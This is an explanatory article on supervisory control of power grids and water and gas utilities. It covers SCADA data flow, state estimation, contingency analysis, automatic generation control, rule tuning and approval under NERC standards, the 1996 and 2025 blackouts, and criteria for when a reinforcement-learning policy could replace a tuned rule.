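# Safe reinforcement learning for supervisory control of power grids and utilities

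## How supervisory control of grids and utilities works

Supervisory control is the part of running a power grid, water network or gas pipeline that takes place in a central control room. The generators, pumps, switches and valves are at scattered sites, most of which have a local controller. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers measurements from these sites and sends commands back. Some commands come from operators and the rest from automatic rules. A supervisory policy is any rule, table, program or learned function that turns the measurements into switching commands or setpoints (target values that local controllers maintain).

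Engineers wrote almost all the supervisory policies in use today. Policies can also be produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator of the network, gets a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the policy must stay within, such as a permitted voltage range. Whether a learned policy is suitable for a control room depends partly on what information arrives there, how late it arrives, and what has to happen between a decision and a switch moving.

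### One measurement on its way in

A bus is the set of conductors in a substation where lines and transformers meet. To measure the voltage at a bus on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission grid, an instrument transformer scales the voltage down to a level that electronics can handle, and a digital device, often a protective relay, turns it into a number. If the number is 221 kV, engineers usually divide it by the nominal 230 kV and write 0.96 per unit (p.u.), which means 4% below nominal.

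The route from there is much the same in every utility, and NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, lays it out. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer at the site, collects the readings. A control server at the control centre polls the RTU at set intervals, stores the reply, compares each value with its acceptable range and puts it on the operators' screens. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of polling intervals. Power grids sit at the fast end: NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) puts the typical figure at two to six seconds. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's large grids.)

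The final draft of AESO's *Section 502.8 SCADA Technical and Operating Requirements* (2017), a rule from Alberta's grid operator, allows either periodic scans or "report by exception", in which the RTU reports a value only after it has moved by more than a set deadband. For voltages above 20 kV, the widest deadband is 0.5 kV, so a 230 kV bus can drift by about 0.2% before the control room receives a new value. The draft also lets data arrive up to 4 seconds late from a power plant of 300 MW or more, up to 15 seconds late from a mid-sized plant, and up to 30 seconds late from a plant under 50 MW.

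The control room therefore combines measurements taken at slightly different times. KTH (2015), the Swedish technical university, defines time skew as the gap between the first and last measurement in a scan. NERC considers the data good enough for balancing the grid. The data is too slow and too loosely timed for anything that must happen within a second, so there are some jobs that no central policy, learned or not, can do.

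### From readings to a consistent picture

Raw meter readings contradict one another. For example, one meter may show 100 MW flowing into a junction while the meters on the two outgoing lines show 60 and 45 MW. Ignoring losses, inflow must equal outflow, so at least one reading is wrong. A program called the state estimator resolves such conflicts. It is part of the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that also tests for possible failures and computes control actions.

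The "state" here has an exact meaning: the voltage magnitude and voltage angle at every bus. Given those and the network model, every flow follows. The estimator looks for the state $x$ that minimises

$$J(x)=\sum_i \frac{(z_i-h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ is the value that the reading would have if the state were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of that meter. Accurate meters count for more. In the junction example, with three equally good meters, the answer is 101.7 MW in and 58.3 and 43.3 MW out: the estimator spreads the 5 MW discrepancy evenly.

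*Design and Analysis of Distributed State Estimation Algorithms Based on Belief Propagation* (2018) lists the steps before and after this least-squares fit. First, a topology processor uses the switch positions to work out how the equipment is connected. An observability analysis then checks whether the available readings are enough to determine the state. After the fit, a bad-data analysis looks for readings that remain far from their fitted values. This last step needs redundant meters. If the 45 MW meter failed and showed 145 MW, the three readings at the junction would reveal an error, but not which meter caused it. A fourth reading, from the far end of the same line, could identify the faulty meter.

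### Testing for the next failure

With a consistent state in hand, the EMS can ask what would happen if something broke. The tool for this is the power flow, the calculation of voltages and line flows that follow from given generation, demand and connections. At each bus $i$ the real power entering the network must satisfy

$$P_i=\sum_j V_iV_j\,(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij})$$

where the $V$ terms are voltage magnitudes, $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle difference between two buses, and $G$ and $B$ describe the electrical properties of the connections. A twin equation covers reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that swings back and forth without delivering net energy. Shortages of it pull voltages down. The equations are nonlinear, so a computer solves them by iteration.

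Grid operators aim for N-1 security, which means the system should stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Real-time contingency analysis checks this by simulating each loss in turn. It removes one element from the model, solves the power flow, records any violations, and restores the element before moving to the next. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) describes the practice in North American control rooms. The simulated cases also include credible double failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same tower, and one run for a large region can cover more than 9,000 cases.

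In one example from a training simulator, three lines run between two substations. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their thermal limit. If either tripped, an operator adding the two loadings mentally would expect the remaining line to reach 140%. The contingency analysis calculated an overload of 34.8%, or a loading of about 135% of the limit. The operator's estimate is close, but it ignores the power that usually shifts to other routes in a meshed grid when a line is lost.

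The software labels a contingency "harmful" if it would push equipment past 100% of its rating or a voltage past its limit, and "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to at least 95% of its rating. When a case fails to solve, operators treat it as a possible voltage collapse until someone, usually an operations engineer, finds out whether the problem is in the grid or the model.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the method. It compares two steady states and assumes that the grid gets safely from one to the other, which may be false after the loss of a large generator or a major tie-line. It checks against predefined limits and cannot calculate new ones as conditions change. It also handles cascades poorly, because it generally keeps equipment in service that would trip after the first failure. A policy that passes every N-1 check in a steady-state simulator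 has only passed a test with these same weaknesses.

### The operator, and one command on its way out

According to Anderson and colleagues, human operators carry out most control actions on the transmission grid, coordinating by telephone with field crews and other control centres. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least every 30 minutes, and to start its operating plan when the assessment shows that a limit has been exceeded. Most utilities run the state estimator and contingency analysis every five minutes, which leaves time to repair a model that fails to solve. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance from one of NERC's regional bodies, defines the assessment as a human judgement on their results.

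If the bus at 0.96 p.u. has a lower limit of 0.95, and the contingency analysis shows that losing a nearby line would lower its voltage to 0.93, the operator looks for the cause and thinks of a remedy. The operator tests the remedy against the present state and then against the other contingencies, and submits it for approval to the reliability coordinator, the body with authority over the wider region. Operators first try free remedies: switching capacitors or reactors, changing generators' voltage setpoints, or switching lines in or out. They then try remedies that cost money, chiefly redispatch, a change to planned generator outputs. They shed customers' load only as a last resort. For limits whose violation could lead to instability or cascading outages, the operator usually has 15 minutes.

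To raise the voltage on a bus, an operator can connect a capacitor bank, which supplies reactive power. The operator selects the bank's breaker on the screen and confirms the command. The control server sends the command to the RTU, which energises the breaker's closing coil, and the capacitor bank connects. Over the next few polls, the breaker's status changes to closed and the bus voltage rises. A setpoint command follows the same route but carries a number, such as a new target voltage for a generator, and the local controller adjusts the equipment to reach it. Where equipment has no remote control, a crew travels to the site and operates it by hand.

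Utilities reported 220 failures of EMS functions to NERC's voluntary programme in 2018–2020, and NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) puts the median outage at about an hour. Nearly half were losses of the state estimator or the contingency analysis. None of the 220 led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. Reports fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, but a narrower reporting rule took effect in 2019 and may explain more of the fall than better software does. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017) suggests that operators monitor the grid during an outage by using the reliability coordinator's results, running offline studies, or posting staff at key substations to read out values as "human RTUs". A learned policy that takes the estimator's output as its input can use these alternatives only if its designers provide them.

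### Control layers by speed

The operator's five-minute cycle is one layer among several. Each layer handles what the faster ones leave over.

| Layer | Time scale | Typical action on a grid | Place of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds | Open the breakers around a short circuit | Substation |
| Local regulators | Seconds | Adjust a turbine's power or a generator's voltage | Power plant or substation |
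| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Send new power setpoints to generators | Control room |
| Supervisory voltage and congestion control | Minutes | Switch capacitors and lines, change voltage setpoints, redispatch | Control room |
| Scheduling | Hours | Decide which generators will run tomorrow | Control room or market operator |

When a grid loses a large generator, its frequency begins to fall. Within seconds, governors, which are local regulators on the turbines, raise output. This stops the fall but does not bring the frequency back to 60 Hz. If the frequency falls too far, under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or less. Automatic generation control (AGC) restores the frequency to its nominal value, in a window that NERC puts at one to ten minutes. Reserves for the next failure are replenished over ten minutes to hours.

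AGC is the clearest existing case of an automatic supervisory policy, and it is simple enough to write down. At least every six seconds the EMS computes the area control error

$$\mathrm{ACE}=(NI_A-NI_S)-10B\,(F_A-F_S)-I_{ME}$$

where $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net exports of the area, $F_A$ and $F_S$ the actual and scheduled frequency, $B$ a negative constant that fixes the area's duty to support frequency (in MW per 0.1 Hz), and $I_{ME}$ a small correction for meter error. Take an area with $B=-50$ that exports 20 MW less than scheduled while the frequency stands at 59.98 Hz. The error is −20 − 10 = −30 MW, and AGC raises generation to cancel it. In Alberta the updated setpoints go out every four seconds.

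AGC and the voltage and congestion layer are fully supervisory because both turn system-wide measurements into commands for local controllers. Protection and local regulation are not, because they act on local readings and must keep working when the link to the control room fails. Scheduling works mainly from forecasts and produces a plan that the supervisory layers correct. Remedial action schemes take a preset action, such as tripping a generator, when defined grid conditions appear. They fit poorly into this order of layers because they address system-wide problems but often act faster than any operator could.

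Control layers can also work against each other. Local voltage regulators commonly adjust a transformer's taps to raise the voltage on the customers' side. When the transmission grid is short of reactive power, raising the taps typically makes the shortage worse and may bring on collapse. Anderson and colleagues report that most US utilities therefore forbid operators from using taps to counter low transmission voltages. A policy that observed only the local voltage would learn to raise the taps even during such a shortage, because doing so works in thousands of ordinary hours.

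### Water and gas

NERC explains frequency control to newcomers by comparing the grid to a water utility, where the tank level represents frequency and the pumps represent generators. Water networks also have supervisory control similar to the grid's. Sensors report tank levels, pressures and flows to RTUs or to programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pump stations. A SCADA server then polls the RTUs and controllers.

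The fastest layer of control in a water utility consists of motor protection and of valves and vessels that absorb pressure surges. In the next layer, one local controller holds the pressure behind a valve at its setpoint, and another starts a pump when a tank falls to a given level and stops it at a higher one. The supervisory layer sets those levels and pressure setpoints and decides which pumps run. Above it, a daily schedule may fill the tanks at night, when electricity is cheap. Pressure must stay high enough to serve every customer and to keep dirty groundwater from seeping in through leaks, but low enough not to burst pipes. A hydraulic simulation serves the same purpose as a power flow calculation in a grid, and a spare pump as large as the biggest one running is the equivalent of N-1.

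Storage gives operators time to correct mistakes. A grid without batteries or reservoirs has only seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines. A water tank changes more slowly, with its level rising or falling at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's area. If 500 cubic metres an hour enter a tank of 1,000 square metres and 300 leave, the water rises 20 centimetres in an hour. A person therefore often has time to notice and reverse a poor supervisory decision about pumping, although pressure can still fail quickly when a pump trips or a main breaks.

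Gas supply lies in between. Compressors take the place of pumps, regulator stations hold local pressures, and the pipes serve as storage because they hold more gas when operators raise the pressure. The supervisory task is to choose compressor and pressure setpoints so that enough gas is in the right pipes before demand peaks, without exceeding the maximum pressure anywhere.

### Computing an action instead of following a rule

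Optimisation computes each control action afresh instead of following a rule fixed in advance, such as a pump's start level. An optimal power flow searches for the generator outputs, voltage setpoints and other controls that minimise a cost, usually fuel or losses, subject to the power-flow equations and to limits on voltages and line loadings. The security-constrained version adds the limits that must hold after each listed contingency. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) describes an emulated EMS in which the state estimator feeds the contingency analysis, the critical contingencies become constraints, and a linear program finds the cheapest dispatch that satisfies them.

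An ordinary optimal power flow deals with one moment, whereas model predictive control plans ahead. It uses a model, the current state and a forecast to optimise a sequence of actions, such as the next 24 hours of pumping. It carries out only the first action, then measures the state again and repeats the calculation, which corrects for forecast errors. Both methods need an adequate model and a solver that finishes in time for every decision.

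### Reinforcement learning on the same bus

Reinforcement learning does most of that computation before the policy goes into service. The voltage problem, for example, requires a decision every five minutes.

The *policy* is the function from states to actions, nowadays usually a neural network. The *state* is its input, which here consists of estimated voltages and flows, the positions of the capacitor breakers, the time of day and perhaps a load forecast. "State" has a broader meaning here than in state estimation. The *action* is one of the permitted commands, such as closing the capacitor, opening it or doing nothing. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to each step, for example −1 for every switching operation, because switching wears the equipment, and −2 for every step in which the voltage is outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here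 a simulated day of 288 steps.

At 17:30 the voltage is 0.96 and demand is rising. Waiting gives a reward of 0 at this step, while closing the capacitor gives −1. But suppose a policy that waits leaves the voltage below the limit for the next six steps and then closes the capacitor anyway. Its rewards total −13, compared with −1 for acting early. To account for such delayed effects, reinforcement learning seeks to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

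One classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate, which uses the result of the step, and the earlier one. At first the estimates are worthless and the program acts largely at random. Over many simulated days, repeated updates carry the −2 penalties back to the estimates for the 17:30 decision, and closing early ends up with the higher estimate. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions with better-than-expected returns more probable.

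This trial and error takes place in a simulator that solves a power flow at each step, since a random action on a live grid could black out a city. After training, engineers can freeze the policy, and each decision then requires a single pass through the neural network, which typically takes milliseconds. The policy replaces the operator's choice or the fixed rule, while the RTUs, local regulators and relays stay in place.

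The simulator has to resemble the grid even as the grid changes, such as when two lines are out for maintenance next month. Anderson and colleagues say that few, if any, of the machine-learning tools proposed for contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms by 2024 because grid topology keeps changing. A learned controller faces the same difficulty. The −2 penalty for breaking the voltage limit creates a different problem. Wherever staying within the limit would reduce the reward by more than the penalty, the best-scoring policy will break the limit. A constrained decision problem avoids this trade-off by keeping the limits separate from the reward.

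## How today's supervisory policies are tuned and approved

A learned policy would usually replace a rule that already works most of the time. To build such a rule, engineers choose a simple form, such as "connect the capacitor bank when the voltage is low", and then tune its few parameters. Tuning is most of the work, because the right values depend on the surrounding grid as much as on the device.

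### Five kinds of rule and their numbers

| Rule | Numbers to tune | Who sets them | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor banks and tap changers | Voltage thresholds, time delays | The utility that owns the equipment | Power flows at peak and light load |
| Voltage schedules | A target voltage for each power plant | The transmission operator | Power flows before and after N-1 outages |
| Automatic generation control (AGC) | Frequency bias, controller gains | The balancing authority, which matches generation to demand in its area | Recorded disturbances, simulation, live adjustment |
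| Remedial action schemes | Arming levels, megawatts to trip | The scheme's owner, with transmission planners | Stability simulations at many levels of power transfer |
| Underfrequency load shedding | Frequency thresholds, share of load per stage, delays | The planning coordinator, which studies a region's future grid | Dynamic simulations of areas short of generation |

A tap changer alters a transformer's ratio in small steps, commonly 0.625% each in North America. It acts only after the voltage on the customers' side has stayed outside a band around the target, called the deadband, for some time. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from a US electricity research institute, gives a typical delay of 10 to 60 seconds before the first step. The delay keeps the tap changer from responding to brief dips, which would wear the mechanism unnecessarily.

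A voltage schedule divides reactive power among power plants. Raising a plant's voltage target makes it produce more reactive power, and lowering the target makes it absorb more. A schedule has little effect if plants can ignore it. EPRI notes that in Spain, a plant complied if 75% of its five-minute samples in each hour met the requirement, so it could miss it for 15 minutes of every hour and still comply.

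NERC's rules require each balancing authority to recalculate the frequency bias used in AGC every year from its area's measured response to frequency disturbances. The gains determine how strongly AGC corrects the area control error in each cycle. Suppose the error is −30 MW, the cycle is four seconds, and the generators need a minute to respond. If AGC ordered another 30 MW in every cycle, it would have ordered 450 MW before the first order took effect, and the area would swing into a large surplus. Engineers therefore keep the gains low. They can refine them on the live grid because a slightly poor gain wastes fuel and adds wear to generators but does not cause a blackout.

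A remedial action scheme has to act within a fraction of a second, so engineers work out its response in advance and store it in an arming table. For a power plant that exports over two parallel lines, the table might specify no tripping while the lines carry less than 1,000 MW, 300 MW of tripping between 1,000 and 1,300 MW, and 600 MW above that. Engineers obtain each row by simulating the loss of the lines at successive flow levels and finding how much generation must trip to keep the rest stable. Each row is valid only for the grid as simulated, so engineers may need a different table when a nearby line is out for maintenance.

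Underfrequency load shedding disconnects load in stages as the frequency falls. For example, an island, a part of the grid cut off from the rest, might have 10,000 MW of load but only 8,000 MW of generation. Its program disconnects 7% of the original load at each of 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 Hz. The first three stages remove 2,100 MW, which turns the shortage into a small surplus, and the frequency recovers. Larger stages could push the frequency too high, while with smaller or slower ones, generators might trip on low frequency before enough load was disconnected. In the south-eastern United States, under the regional standard of the reliability body SERC, planning coordinators design the program, and transmission owners and distribution companies own and run the relays.

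### A capacitor bank that never settles

Suppose a capacitor bank raises the voltage at its bus by 0.015 p.u. Its rule connects the bank when the voltage falls below 0.980 p.u. and disconnects it above 0.990 p.u. If the voltage falls to 0.979 p.u., the bank connects, the voltage rises to 0.994 p.u., and the rule disconnects the bank. The voltage then returns to 0.979 p.u. and the cycle, which engineers call hunting, starts again. A time delay slows hunting but doesn't stop it. With five minutes between operations, the breaker would still operate 288 times in a day of constant demand.

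To find the deadband that stops the hunting, let $v$ be the voltage without the bank, $\Delta$ the rise that the bank causes, and $V_{on}$ and $V_{off}$ the two thresholds. The rule connects the bank if $v<V_{on}$ and then disconnects it if $v+\Delta>V_{off}$. Both conditions hold when

$$V_{off}-\Delta<v<V_{on}$$

With the numbers above, the bank hunts whenever $v$ lies between 0.975 and 0.980. No such range exists if

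$$V_{off}-V_{on}\ge\Delta$$

The deadband must therefore be at least as wide as the 0.015 p.u. step. If the bank still connects below 0.980, it should disconnect no lower than 0.995.

A real setting needs a margin for measurement error. If the meter can be off by 0.002 in either direction, it may read too low before the bank connects and too high afterwards, so the minimum width grows to 0.015 + 2 × 0.002 = 0.019. An engineer might choose 0.020.

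The step also changes with the grid. It roughly equals the bank's reactive power divided by the short-circuit power at the bus, a measure of how strongly the rest of the grid holds the voltage steady there. A bank of 30 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) at a bus with 2,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of short-circuit power gives a step of 30/2,000 = 0.015. If a line outage cuts the short-circuit power to 1,200 MVA, the step rises to 0.025 and the hunting returns despite the wider deadband. The engineer could widen the deadband again, but the voltage would drift further before the rule acted.

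A test can easily miss the fault. The original rule connects the bank once and leaves it on when the initial voltage is 0.970, and it does nothing when the initial voltage is 0.985, so an engineer who simulated only those two cases would approve the setting.

### Why simulation is the main test

Engineers cannot look for such faults by experimenting on the live grid, so some procedures go into service without a full trial. In October 2026, Spain's energy regulator warned that the country's process for restoring power after a blackout had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

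Waiting for a real emergency to test a supervisory policy doesn't work well either. Load shedding and remedial action schemes exist for events that may not occur for decades, and each event tests only one setting under one set of conditions. Ordinary operating data contains almost no information about how a rule behaves when the grid is near collapse.

The number of possible failures is another obstacle. A grid model with 3,400 branches, meaning lines and transformers, has 3,400 single outages. The number of pairs is

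$$\frac{3{,}400\times3{,}399}{2}=5{,}778{,}300$$

and there are about 6.5 billion sets of three. If a computer solves ten power flows a second, the single outages take under six minutes, the pairs almost a week and the triples about 21 years. That covers one level of demand and one pattern of generation. It also covers only steady states. A dynamic simulation, which follows generators and controls through the seconds after a fault, takes much longer per case.

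Planners therefore select the cases they expect to be worst. An experienced engineer can often guess which those are for a deadband or an arming table. But a neural network may fail in cases nobody would think to test, so a learned policy also needs statistical tests.

### What North American standards require

Most utilities approve their own capacitor and tap-changer settings. Outside parties review rules that could cause an outage across a large area, and three NERC standards specify the required simulations.

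| Standard | Subject of the simulation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-012-2 | Every remedial action scheme, including its failure and its mistaken operation | At least every five full calendar years |
| PRC-006-5 | The load-shedding program in each potential island, for generation shortages of up to 25% of load | At least every five years |
| TPL-001-5.1 | The planned grid under single failures and specified multiple failures | Every year, with reuse of studies up to five years old if they still apply |

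Of the three, PRC-012 is the closest to a licensing process. Before a new or modified scheme enters service, its owner must submit the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review them. The owner must resolve any problems before switching the scheme on. In the periodic evaluation, the planning coordinator checks that the scheme still serves its purpose and does not interfere with other schemes. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) requires that the grid still meet its performance requirements if a single component of the scheme fails when the scheme should act. A scheme is exempt from this requirement if it has "limited impact", meaning that it cannot cause or contribute to cascading outages, instability or voltage collapse, whether it fails to operate or operates by mistake.

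In addition to simulation checks, owners must analyse each time these schemes operate or fail to operate, normally within 120 days. They must also test the working equipment every six years, or every twelve years for limited-impact schemes.

Under PRC-006, the simulated frequency must stay above a specified curve and settle between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. NERC's *PRC-006-5* requires a dynamic simulation for this because a steady-state calculation would miss the relative timing of load shedding and generator trips. The text published by WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, lists generators that the model must include individually, such as units above 20 MVA whose protection would disconnect them earlier than the standard's curve assumes, worsening the shortage that load shedding is meant to correct.

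NERC's *TPL-001-5.1* covers the grid as a whole and requires an annual assessment that combines steady-state, short-circuit and stability analyses. Because there are millions of possible pairs of outages, the standard lets planners study those they expect to have the most severe effects, provided they record their reasons. The steady-state studies must also represent automatic devices that affect the results, including tap changers and switched capacitors, so a deadband chosen inside one utility becomes part of the regional model. If a learned policy replaced that deadband, planners would need a version of the policy that runs in their own software.

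Version numbers matter because requirements change between versions. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), an order from the US federal energy regulator, approved PRC-012-2. NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* then allowed 36 months, which put the standard into force in January 2021. NERC's board adopted PRC-006-5 in August 2020, according to NERC's petition for its approval. In November 2025, Espino's *TPL-001-5.1 Transmission System Planning* (2025) still presented version 5.1 to Texas utilities as the applicable transmission planning standard. Ianni's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024) lists a separate timetable for correcting problems that arise when a protection component without a backup fails.

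### August 1996: a model that stayed stable

All of these studies depend on accurate models. On 10 August 1996, western North America was hot, and the Pacific Northwest was exporting large amounts of power to California. A heavily loaded 500 kV line in Oregon sagged into a tree and tripped. Within minutes other lines failed, and generators at the McNary dam on the Columbia River began to trip. Power started to swing between north and south about once every four seconds, and each swing was larger than the last. The lines between Oregon and California opened, the western grid broke into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

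When engineers simulated the same sequence with the standard planning model, the swings died away. Dmitry Kosterev, Carson Taylor and William Mittelstadt of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal transmission operator in the Northwest, published an account of the mismatch in 1999. To reproduce the recorded oscillation, they had to correct several parts of the model together. Their changes included better representations of the high-voltage direct-current link to Los Angeles and of customers' electric motors. They also removed the modeled governor response of many thermal power plants, because those plants actually ran at a fixed output.

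This error was dangerous because a planner using the old model would have judged the exports safe. Studies with more computing power or a longer list of contingencies would have repeated the mistake in every case that depended on the same generators and loads.

Western utilities responded by testing generators and correcting their models. In May 2001 they deliberately tripped large generators with AGC switched off to see how the remaining plants reacted. The thermal plants contributed much less than the models predicted. Live experiments like these are possible when they are small, planned and reversible, and they can expose errors that engineers would otherwise discover in a blackout. The utilities adopted new governor models, and from 2002 they represented part of the load as motors.

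Model validation later became mandatory across North America. NERC's MOD-033 standard requires planning coordinators to compare their models with the real grid at least every 24 months. They compare a simulated power flow with measured conditions, and a dynamic simulation with the recorded response to a local disturbance. If no suitable disturbance occurs in that time, they use the next one. The related standards MOD-026 and MOD-027 originally required owners of large generators to verify their voltage-control and governor models about every ten years.

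Periodic checks can still miss risks from new equipment. In 2023, a protection fault tripped a single 500 kV line in Brazil, and the resulting cascade cut power to about 30 million people. According to EPRI, the operator was unaware of the risk because of inaccurate models of inverter-based plants, such as wind and solar farms, whose behaviour depends largely on software.

### April 2025: rules too slow for rising voltage

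Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as the first of its kind and says generators disconnected in a cascade as voltages rose. A panel of 49 experts published its final report on 20 March 2026.

In the preceding half hour, operators had damped two oscillations on the grid by reconnecting transmission lines and reducing exports to France. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why both measures raised the voltage. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. When operators spread the same power over more lines, or send less of it, each line carries less current and absorbs less reactive power, so the voltage rises.

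From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed moved in proportion to their real power. At a power factor of 0.98, a fall of 500 MW removes about 100 Mvar of absorption, much like switching off a large reactor, a coil that absorbs reactive power. The voltage rose again. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW and then 928 MW followed within about 20 seconds, and each loss pushed the voltage up further. By 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed.

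Several of the tuned rules were of no help:

- Tap changers reacted too slowly. EPRI found voltage rises of more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, while many tap changers were still waiting to make their first step.
- Operators switched Spain's shunt reactors by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's own presentation, puts the connected share at about 58% of capacity at 12:32. There was no time to connect the rest. In France, according to Bialek, about half of the reactors can connect automatically.
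- Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV (1.0875 p.u.), against 420 kV (1.05 p.u.) in Portugal. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left almost no margin. Many had protection that tripped even earlier.
- Load shedding worked as designed and made the overvoltage worse, because disconnecting customers unloaded the lines. Bialek adds that the investigation found that blocking it would not have saved the grid.

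Conventional power plants were supposed to hold the voltage. Several large ones missed the 75% requirement, and Spain imposed no financial penalty for that.

The simulations in Spain failed differently from those of 1996. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had run a day-ahead study to decide how many voltage-controlling generators it needed and where. One of the two it had chosen for the south-west became unavailable overnight, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. During the morning, operators performed more than a hundred manual switching actions. EPRI points out that the public reports do not show which of the resulting network configurations anyone had studied. Iberdrola and Endesa, two generating companies with an interest in who is blamed, paid for EPRI's review, which predates the panel's final findings. But EPRI is right that a study of the previous day's plan is weak evidence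 of how a grid will behave once it has lost a generator and gained ten lines.

Even an up-to-date study could have misled the operator, because a model that assumed protection settings complied with the law would have shown plants staying connected that actually tripped. Small rooftop solar systems, which operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected as the voltage rose. Planners could have checked their models against two earlier warnings. On 22 April, voltages in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places, and two days later they fell almost as fast.

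Simulation became useful again once investigators had the recordings. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The oscillations could not be fully reconstructed, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, because the grid had too few phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings many times a second.

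### What changed in Europe

In its voluntary recommendations, the panel called for generators to respond to voltage wherever possible, for reactors to switch automatically, and for Spain to keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. It also asked grid operators to check the actual protection settings of power plants. For model validation, it proposed sharing dynamic models across Europe and saving a common snapshot of the grid immediately after any major event, so that engineers in different countries can run simulations from the same starting point.

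Spain had begun to change its rules before the report appeared. In October 2025, according to Bialek, Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage under a new rule. Sharp voltage swings returned that autumn. On 1 October, Red Eléctrica told control centres how gradually renewable plants should change output when their schedules changed, according to the regulator, CNMC (2025). CNMC approved urgent temporary measures on 20 October. The official gazette, BOE (2026), records four extensions before a further set of changes replaced them on 19 January 2026. These changes are also temporary, and CNMC (2026) committed to reviewing them within a year.

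At a February 2026 meeting recorded in a Red Eléctrica consultation document, participants reported that many renewable plants could control voltage but could not receive the setpoints that the new voltage rule requires. By the end of October, 15 GW of the 32.5 GW of renewable capacity able to provide voltage control had approval to do so, according to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*. About 5 GW of that had joined in the previous three months. A simulator that still gave all of these plants a fixed power factor would now predict the wrong voltage response, and a policy trained in it would learn from those errors.

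## Choosing which policies a learned controller could replace

Most tuned rules could be improved, but a learned controller is a sensible replacement for only a few of them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, advises utilities to check whether an established technology meets their needs before considering a more complex AI system. Seven criteria cover most of that check: how much time is available for each decision, whether operators can undo an action, how bad the worst outcome of a wrong action would be, how good the simulator is, whether a safe fallback exists, how much the tuned rule can still be improved on, and whether an optimiser already solves the problem.

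### Applying the criteria

The possible gain is a sensible place to start, because a small one can end the inquiry early. Suppose a water utility spends $100,000 a year on electricity for pumping. An optimiser that knew last year's demand and prices in advance could have stayed within the same limits for $88,000. No policy could have done better, so a replacement could have saved at most $12,000. If model predictive control with ordinary forecasts would have spent $90,000, a learned policy could have saved at most $2,000 more than that.

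The worst outcome determines how rare mistakes have to be. A policy that saves $G$ a year, but adds a yearly probability $p$ of an accident costing $L$, breaks even when

$$p=\frac{G}{L}$$

A policy that gains $2,000 a year and could cause an accident costing $1 million breaks even at one accident in 500 years. For a transmission policy that saves $1 million a year and could cause a $1 billion blackout, the break-even rate is one in 1,000 years. No trial is long enough to measure such rates, so the utility would have to show that something other than the policy's own decisions prevents the accident.

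A learned controller can prevent harm only if measurements arrive and equipment responds in time. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, give the example of a battery that should respond within one second but whose data takes five seconds to arrive. A better policy cannot fix that delay. When an hour is available, an optimiser has time to finish, so a neural network's speed adds little.

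Whether operators can undo an action depends on how quickly they notice the mistake. If a policy wrongly stops the pumps that fill a water tank, the level might fall 30 centimetres an hour. With 1.5 metres to spare, the operators have five hours to correct the mistake. A transmission operator may have less than a minute once generators begin to trip.

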